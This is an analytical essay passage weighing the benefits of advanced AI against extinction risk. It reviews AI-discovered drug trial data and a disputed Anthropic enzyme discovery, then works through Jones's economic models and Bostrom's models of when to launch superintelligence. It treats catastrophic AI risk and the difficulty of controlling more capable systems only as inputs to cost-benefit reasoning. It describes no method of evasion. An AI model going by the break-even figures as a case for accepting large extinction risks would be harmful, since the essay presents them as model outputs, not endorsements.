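A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests whether it is safe, Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether it works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The most widely used success rates for AI-discovered drugs come from Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, who looked at 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with Phase I results had succeeded, or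 about 87 per cent. Only 10 had Phase II results, and 4 of those had succeeded.

The Phase I figure is well above the historical range of 40 to 65 per cent, while the Phase II figure looks ordinary. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives one explanation, which is that the two phases test different things. Success in Phase I depends largely on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. Success in Phase II depends on whether the drug's target, usually a protein, matters in the disease, and AI has not yet made researchers much better at knowing that.

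Even the Phase I advantage is disputed. As *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports, the chemist Andreas Bender and his colleagues point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI. The data also have problems. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from minor help with one step to a fully automated search, and many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

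BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a more favourable view from the data company PitchBook, which compares the 40 per cent success rate in Phase II with an industry average of 29 per cent. But ten compounds are too few to settle the matter, because four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 74 per cent.

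Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 35 per cent of AI-discovered drugs pass both Phase I and Phase II (0.875 × 0.4). The share for other drugs is 20 per cent, if half pass Phase I and 40 per cent of those pass Phase II. That would be a valuable improvement, but less than a doubling. The consultants themselves concluded that the net effect is positive but modest, according to the economics publication ProMarket.

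Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one example of how long the later stages take. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The first patient in the Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year, and its leading investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

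Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in two Phase III trials, about 70 per cent of patients on it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on placebo and 31 per cent on an existing drug, apremilast. The manufacturer, Takeda, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI drug", though zasocitinib may be hailed as that if approved. Even a very successful drug will therefore have taken about seven years to get from discovery to a decision.

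Other candidates have failed. The company Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited effect, and BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after a setback with its leading drug, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Most conventional drugs fail too, so a few failures are weak evidence about AI in particular.

This evidence shows that designing a molecule faster saves only part of the time it takes to produce a medicine. To speed up the rest, AI would have to predict much more reliably which treatments will work in people, or shorten the trials. Amodei's prediction could still be right, because the tools behind these drugs were far weaker than the AI he describes.

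### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that seemed closer to what Amodei had described. Its scientists gave AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search huge genetic databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, and Amodei wrote that it might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

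Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He said he had found the enzymes in 2022, before Anthropic released Claude, and a 2023 patent filing lists him as a co-inventor. He had also shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper with Claude, and worried that Anthropic might have used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports both accounts.

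Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic used his work. He now thinks it more likely that human experts had a larger role in guiding the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

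Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the underlying enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. The company claims to have recognised that the enzyme and the repeating pattern form a system. Mestre says his group had recognised this more than a year earlier.

If Anthropic is right that Claude found the system without any help from Mestre's work, the result is good evidence that AI can do a kind of search that would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. This supports Amodei's claim that AI can compress research. But the Copenhagen group had found the same system, apparently well before the agents did, so the world would have had it without Claude. At most, the AI search produced the result sooner or with less labour.

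No one yet knows whether the discovery is useful, either. Nobody has established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was impressed that the agents had used their own judgement about what was interesting, but says most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

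### From the laboratory to the patient

The science writer Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, agrees with Amodei about what slows biology down, but considers those obstacles more important. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold in 25 years but has stopped falling since 2020. Experiments also go wrong for reasons that no database would reveal. One laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because of a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket.

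McCarty's more serious objection is that biologists still know too little about cells. If they put a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*, they usually cannot predict whether the cell will make a working protein. Hundreds of the bacterium's own genes still have no known function, although it is the most studied microbe. Some researchers want to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but they would first need far better measurements of real cells. McCarty therefore thinks the powerful AI that is supposed to transform biology depends partly on progress in biology. Amodei would answer that AI can design the instruments and direct the experiments that supply the missing data. That is plausible, but the first years after powerful AI arrives might then be spent building equipment and collecting data rather than curing diseases.

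Laboratory robots are a further constraint. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Until they are, the pace of testing will depend on people, however many good ideas an AI produces.

Discoveries save lives only after someone has tested, manufactured and delivered them to patients. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs but hospitals could run only twice as many trials, the number of approved drugs would roughly double, unless the new candidates were much better than the old ones. Delivery can take even longer. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on Amodei's essay, objects that existing medicines still haven't reached huge numbers of people. Amodei takes this problem seriously, and points out that determined campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly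 eradicated polio. But those campaigns also show that distributing existing treatments can save a great many lives without superintelligence.

### Marginal upside

Marginal upside is the part of the benefit that only the risky step can bring, after subtracting what safer technology would bring anyway. Suppose that a typical person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 60 if it went well. Counting only years of life, the break-even risk is

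1 − 40/60 = 33 per cent.

Now suppose that safer tools, such as specialised AI for designing drugs, would give the same person 50 years. Superintelligence then adds only 10 years instead of 20, and the break-even risk is

1 − 50/60 = 17 per cent.

A project with a 25 per cent extinction risk would pass the first test and fail the second, even though superintelligence brings 60 years in both cases. If safer tools gave 55 years, the break-even risk would be 8 per cent.

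The general rule is simple. Let N₀ be the value of the future with neither superintelligence nor the safer tools, and let s be the share of the gain, V − N₀, that the safer tools would bring by themselves. The break-even risk is then

(1 − s) × (1 − N₀/V).

If safer tools bring half the gain, the break-even risk falls by half, and if they bring 90 per cent of the gain, it falls by 90 per cent. This assumes the tools carry no extinction risk of their own, which may be too generous, since a tool that designs useful genes might also help someone design a dangerous virus. But if the safer tools carried a 2 per cent risk, their 50 years would be worth 49, and the break-even risk for superintelligence would rise only from 17 to 18 per cent.

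Amodei's forecasts do not separate these two parts of the benefit. He compares AI's progress with what human biologists would achieve unaided, and he argues that they would cure most cancer and most mental illness within about a century. For those diseases, AI's contribution is speed. That matters enormously to people who would otherwise die in the meantime, but narrower AI could supply some of the same speed. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. General-purpose models that fall well short of superintelligence help too. Anthropic announced that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time it took to write up clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*).

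It is also unclear how capable AI would have to be to bring about the compressed century. Amodei's "powerful AI" may fall short of superintelligence, although millions of fast copies working together might amount to it. He expects AI to keep improving after that point, but with diminishing returns, because experiments and institutions will increasingly limit progress. If he is right, the first AI researchers of Nobel standard would bring a large part of the medical benefit, and far more intelligent successors would add less. Each further gain in intelligence may well add more extinction risk, however, because more intelligent systems would be harder to control. That is a reason to stop at an intermediate level, at least for a while. Stopping there helps only if that level is reasonably safe, and Amodei's warnings in *The Adolescence of Technology* are about AI of roughly this kind.

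### Gains that may need superintelligence

Defenders of the gamble can reply that safer tools are least likely to bring the most valuable gains. AlphaFold learned from decades of carefully collected data on protein structures. Nobody has comparable data on how to reverse ageing, which involves most of the body and plays out over decades. Solving it might require an AI that can understand the whole process and invent new ways to study it. If so, specialised tools might cure many separate diseases but not stop people from dying of old age.

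In Bostrom's simplest model, people have a life expectancy of about 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well. Raising life expectancy under the safer alternative from 40 years to 50 therefore lowers the break-even risk, at which both options give the same life expectancy, only from 97 to 96 per cent.

But it is uncertain whether ageing is a problem of this kind. Amodei guesses that researchers most need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that quickly shows whether a treatment is slowing ageing, so that they do not have to wait decades for people to die. Less capable AI might help to find one. Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate how far a body has aged. A better reading on these clocks may not mean a longer life, and even a superintelligence might need many years of observation to find out whether it does.

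The defenders' reply can hold even if much of this doubt is justified. If superintelligence that goes well has only a 1 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60, V is 73.4 years. Compared with safer tools that give 50 years, the break-even risk is then 32 per cent, nearly twice the 17 per cent in the earlier example. But if the safer tools had even a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to 1,400 years, their value would rise to 56.75 years and the break-even risk would fall to 23 per cent. The result depends heavily on two small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

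## How much risk economic abundance would justify

Company leaders promise both longer lives and far greater wealth. Economists who have calculated how much extinction risk the wealth alone would justify usually find that it isn't much, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer compared with what they would lose by dying.

The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. It appeared first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and then in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones supposes that AI could make consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, but might also kill everyone. The working paper contains a running-time model, in which humanity decides how long to run a dangerous AI, and an adoption model, in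 which it decides once whether to use AI at all.

### The value of a year of life

Jones compares survival with consumption by asking how much money people would give up for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a similar figure. A 40-year-old may have another 40 years to live, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones puts annual American consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

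A year of life can be worth more than people spend in it because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, do far more good than the last few thousand. A year is also worth more to rich people. They have more to enjoy and miss each dollar less, so they would give up many more dollars to stay alive. Jones's results depend heavily on how fast the value of a year rises with wealth.

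### Risk aversion and bounded utility

Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

Let c be consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and let death have a value of zero. If a year of life is now worth six years' consumption, the value of living for a year, u, is

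- 6 + ln c when γ = 1,
- 7 − 1/c when γ = 2,
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ = 3.

| Consumption compared with the US average today | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so a person's life can get better without limit. When γ is 2, a year of life can't be worth more than 7, and a person with ten times today's average consumption is already at 6.9.

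### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the running-time model, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI is on, and each year carries an extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the math simple, Jones treats all the growth and risk as happening at once and assumes that consumption then stays constant forever.

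Suppose humanity considers running the AI for one more year. It would risk losing u with probability δ. It would gain extra consumption of g × c, and each unit of that is worth u′, the value of a little more consumption. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × u < g × c × u′.

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′ shows that humanity should stop when

u/(c × u′) = g/δ.

Humanity should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, this ratio is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six.

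How long it takes for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption depends on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. The AI runs for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. The AI runs for about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2 per cent.

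If the extinction risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so humanity should stop at once, whatever γ is. An increase of one percentage point therefore changes the result from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on. Jones chose both risk figures purely for illustration, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than one percentage point.

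The value of life matters nearly as much. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. At that value, with log utility and a risk of 2 per cent a year, humanity should run the AI for five years, accepting a total risk of almost 10 per cent.

Jones also points out that poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people, since extra consumption benefits them more. With γ = 2 and a risk of 1 per cent a year, someone with half the average American's consumption would want the AI to run for about 11 years, while someone with twice the average would not want it to run at all.

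### Whether to adopt AI at all

The adoption model is closer to the break-even condition, p < 1 − N/V. If humanity never uses AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. If humanity adopts it, there is a single extinction risk, p, at the start, and consumption then grows at 10 per cent a year for ever if people survive. Jones also considers an extreme case, a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

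He then allows for the possibility that AI improves health. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either leaves this death rate unchanged or cuts it to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
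|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

With γ = 2, making consumption infinite raises the break-even risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, so the gain from unlimited wealth is at most one seventh of the value a year would then have. At the discount rate Jones uses, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain without AI, which leaves a break-even risk of one fourteenth, or 7.1 per cent. With γ = 3, the gain is at most one thirteenth, and ordinary growth would bring two thirds of it.

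Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra wealth does, because a second century at today's standard of living contains as many good years as the first. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive to enjoy anything.

Jones discounts future welfare at a net rate of 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1 per cent. At a total of 2 per cent, a constant yearly benefit that lasts for ever is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. If AI halves mortality, the total falls to 1.5 per cent and the same benefit is worth 66.7 times its yearly amount. The break-even risk is then

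1 − 50/66.7 = 25 per cent,

even if AI adds nothing to consumption. That accounts for most of the 29 and 26.5 per cent in the table.

### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. Lowering the net discount rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent reduces the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent with γ = 3. As the total discount rate, including mortality, approaches zero, the break-even risk does too, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

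If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to about 91 per cent with either value of γ. The total discount rate is now 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so a constant yearly benefit is worth about 182 times its yearly amount without AI and 2,000 times with it. The future with AI is therefore about eleven times as valuable, which justifies accepting a risk that high.

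But most of that extra value comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years it would be about 150 times as large as without AI. Jones argues that this growth is not essential, and gives an example where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Without discounting, the break-even risk is then 50 per cent, which is still very high but well below 91 per cent. The extra population growth explains the difference.

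In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on the value of additional people. This version of the model assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The acceptable risk is then 52 per cent if twice as many people are twice as good, 36 per cent if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and 8 per cent if that value levels off even faster.

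### Setting a 10 to 25 per cent risk beside these figures

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would not by itself justify a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If AI also doubled life expectancy, a 25 per cent risk would be justified, though only narrowly when γ is 3. With log utility, 10 per cent growth would justify that risk by itself. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent also covers catastrophes short of extinction, which Jones's model leaves out.

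The value of γ is therefore crucial, and estimates of it vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts reasonable estimates between 0.7 and 2, with most above 1, and uses 1.5 as its main case. Putting 1.5 into Jones's adoption model gives a break-even risk of about 10 per cent for fast growth, 17 per cent for infinite consumption, and 34 per cent for fast growth with half the mortality. So growth alone might barely justify a risk at the low end of the range, but not one at the high end.

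Someone who defends a 25 per cent risk on Jones's figures must therefore either rely on longer life or assume an unusually low γ. In slides for a talk in July 2025, Jones reported the 33 per cent result for log utility and wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. Low risk aversion might help explain why some of them find the gamble attractive, but it does not show that other people should accept it. The slides also give a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, which matches the working paper's adoption model only for γ = 3.

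The argument from longer life must also count only the benefits that safer technology wouldn't bring. With γ = 2, the break-even risk falls from 29 to about 18 per cent if safer technology would cut mortality from 1 to 0.75 per cent and superintelligence would cut it to 0.5 per cent. If safer technology would bring the whole reduction, but with slower growth in wealth, the break-even risk falls to about 4 per cent. Jones's model therefore supports taking a large risk only to the extent that people need dangerous AI to live longer.

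### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

Jones does not claim to settle whether humanity should shut AI down. He acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, which may make it better to delay, but neither of his models includes a delay. He says that calculations like his apply once nobody can reduce the risk any further.

The running-time model also compares AI with no growth at all. Suppose that consumption would grow at a rate g₀ whenever the AI was off, that growth and risk arrived year by year, and that society discounted future welfare at a rate r. With log utility, humanity should then stop when

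6 + ln c + g₀/r = (g − g₀)/δ.

Ordinary growth appears twice in this formula. It makes the future that humanity risks more valuable, and it reduces the extra growth that AI provides. If AI growth is 10 per cent, ordinary growth is 2 per cent, the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year and the discount rate is 2 per cent, humanity should run the AI for 10 years instead of 40, with a total risk of about 10 per cent instead of 33. Humanity should not run the AI at all if the discount rate is 1 per cent, or at either discount rate if γ = 2.

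A high break-even risk is a poor guide to when to build. The adoption model is the better one for examining delay because it already includes ordinary growth. When γ = 2 and growth is 10 per cent, the case most favourable to AI is the one in which it also halves mortality, and the break-even risk is 29 per cent. A project with a 10 per cent extinction risk is well below that level, but waiting a year would have a higher expected value if it lowered the risk to about 9.5 per cent. If the risk were 25 per cent, lowering it to about 24.8 per cent would be enough. People who wait still live that year at today's standard of living, and they can adopt AI afterwards. Their main losses are a year of AI's lower mortality and a year's delay in its other benefits. The closer a project's risk is to break-even, the less the project offers over the status quo, and the less people lose by postponing it.

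### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths

Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person faces a 10 per cent chance of dying either way, so the two are the same to someone who cares only about their own survival. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this feeling seriously could lower the break-even risk.

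There is a reason besides sentiment to treat extinction as worse than many separate deaths. A population can recover from losing 10 per cent of its members, but not from extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an evolutionary argument that natural selection favours more caution about a risk shared by a whole group than about separate risks of the same size to its members. The evolutionary origin of a preference does not prove that it is right. But the estimates Jones uses, of what people pay to protect their own lives, do not measure how much they care about everybody else's survival.

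A related problem is that these models use the same parameter, γ, to set how fast extra consumption loses value, how willing people are to exchange present for future consumption, and how much extinction risk they should accept for wealth. Someone who dislikes financial risk might feel quite differently about extinction, so evidence about the first may be a poor guide to the second.

### A model with much lower break-even risks

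*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches far more cautious conclusions than Jones. Its main case assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 3 per cent, and γ is 1.5. The break-even level for a one-time risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28 per cent. With log utility and the other assumptions unchanged, it is 45 per cent.

The same model also covers an AI that is certain to kill everyone eventually. In the main case, humanity should accept such an AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. Extinction that late counts for little because, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after 196 years makes up only about 0.28 per cent of the future's total value. If the risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, humanity should not build the AI at all in the main case.

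The low figure of 0.28 per cent depends on a questionable assumption about the value of life. The model assigns zero value to a year lived on the minimum consumption needed to survive, and measures today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. The published results imply a multiple of about 47,000. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, compared with the $250,000 Jones infers from the value of safety. Using Jones's ratio of 6 instead of 430, with the same growth, discount rate and γ, raises the break-even risk from 0.28 to about 16 per cent.

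Jones's assumption fits Americans better but gives absurd results for poor people. With γ = 2, his formula values a year of life at 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average. This value falls to zero at one seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000.

A formula with a single γ apparently cannot describe both how much rich people value their lives and the fact that very poor people's lives are worth living. Jones uses his version to compare today's American standard of living with a richer one, and it is more credible for that purpose. His cutoffs don't establish how much risk the whole world should accept, because much of humanity consumes far less than the average American.

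### Spending money to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by restricting economic activity, giving up nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

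The standard value of life gives a similar result. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that sum could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

To include that, Jones lets s be the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk. The best level of spending satisfies

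s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent and a remaining life is worth 180 years' consumption, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, so society should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk.

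In his main case, he is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. He assumes that half of a 1 per cent extinction risk is avoidable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. This would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

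Nobody has good evidence on how effectively spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10 per cent, instead of 2, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

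These results hold even without the pessimism about growth that comes with a high γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that even with log utility, which makes abundance very attractive, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. That calculation assumes growth of 30 per cent a year and a payment that removes the risk completely, so it estimates what safety would be worth, not how much safety anyone could buy. Someone who accepts the gamble on AI because the benefits are so large therefore also has a strong reason to pay to make it safer.

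AI companies have much less reason to pay, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones thinks the companies' decisions are almost certainly inefficient for society without some intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

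## How much risk longer lives would justify

In Jones's models, the prospect of wealth justifies only a small extinction risk unless people are unusually willing to gamble, but the prospect of living twice as long can justify a risk of 25 per cent or more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if the aim is to give the people alive today as many good years as possible. In most of his models, the best choice is to launch at once or after a few years, even if the launch might well kill everyone.

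The basic idea predates the 2026 paper, which adds the numbers. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that the book noted that the person-affecting view favours speed, because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics liken building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, while refusing to build superintelligence would not make anyone alive today safe. He responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

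This is why Bostrom draws a comparison with a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. Leaving the disease alone carries a small risk each day, which adds up over time, whereas surgery carries a large risk on a single day. When to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much he values later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available next year. Bostrom's models include a counterpart to each of these factors.

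The comparison suits individuals better than humanity. Every person will die, but others are born, and the species has no illness bound to kill it within decades. The patient also decides for himself whether to have the operation, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

### Launching now or never

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that a successful launch would lead to treatments for ageing that give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year. At that rate, a person could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400.

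If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. Better lives matter more when the extra years are few. If people could expect only 60 years instead of 1,400, making those years twice as good would raise the limit from 33 to 67 per cent.

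A launch with a 96 per cent extinction risk would raise people's life expectancy from 40 years to 56. That average combines a 96 per cent chance of dying at once with a 4 per cent chance of living for centuries, so hardly anyone would live for about 56 years.

When a reader described a 97 per cent risk as acceptable on this model, Bostrom rejected that interpretation. The model shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. The figure is a break-even risk, not Bostrom's Faust parameter. The simple model also leaves out who gains and who loses, gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the fiftieth, and covers only the choice between launching now and never launching.

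### The option to wait

Waiting costs lives through ordinary deaths and saves them through safety research.

A simplified rule shows how the two balance. Let m be the share of people who die each year, r the current extinction risk from launching, and s the proportion by which that risk falls each year. The rule ignores the value of the years before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400. If humanity waits a year, a share m of people lose their chance of a very long life, which was 1 − r. Everyone else's chance of surviving the launch rises by s × r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

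s × r > m × (1 − r)

so humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to

r = m/(m + s).

Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, so he sets m at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. If s is 10 per cent, humanity should launch once the risk falls to 2.5/12.5, or 20 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about nine years.

Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has the same form, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out, while this rule uses the yearly chance that a person dies. Considering the survival of people alive today instead of the survival of the species raises the acceptable risk from about 1 per cent in the earlier example to 20 per cent.

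The exact formula in Bostrom's appendix also counts the years before the launch and the small death rate after it, m₁, which is 1/1,400. Humanity should launch when

r = (m − m₁)/(m + k)

where k = −ln(1 − s) is the continuous rate that corresponds to a yearly fall of s. With the same numbers, this gives a launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent after 9.4 years, so the simplified rule is close. The table combines waiting times published by Bostrom with the launch risks that his formula implies.

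| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

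Bostrom's published wait of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year looks like a mistake. His formula gives about 31 years, and 14.3 is also the figure he gives for an 80 per cent risk.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting saves fewer people than die of ordinary causes in the meantime, so launching at a 50 per cent risk is the best option in the model. If the risk falls by 99 per cent a year, one year of research removes nearly all of it, so waiting longer gains little. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest recommended wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year.

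When progress is slow, launching early is safe only in comparison with the alternatives. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent and life expectancy is 774 years. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk to about 6 per cent, but more than half of the people now alive would die in the meantime, and life expectancy would be about 507 years.

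Binder warns that selfish actors would accept riskier gambles than humanity should, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction. The simplified rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent and the developer intends to launch when it falls to 20 per cent, which will take between six and seven years. If a breakthrough then halves the risk overnight, the developer launches at once, years earlier than planned but with the same 20 per cent risk of extinction.

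### How many people die during the wait

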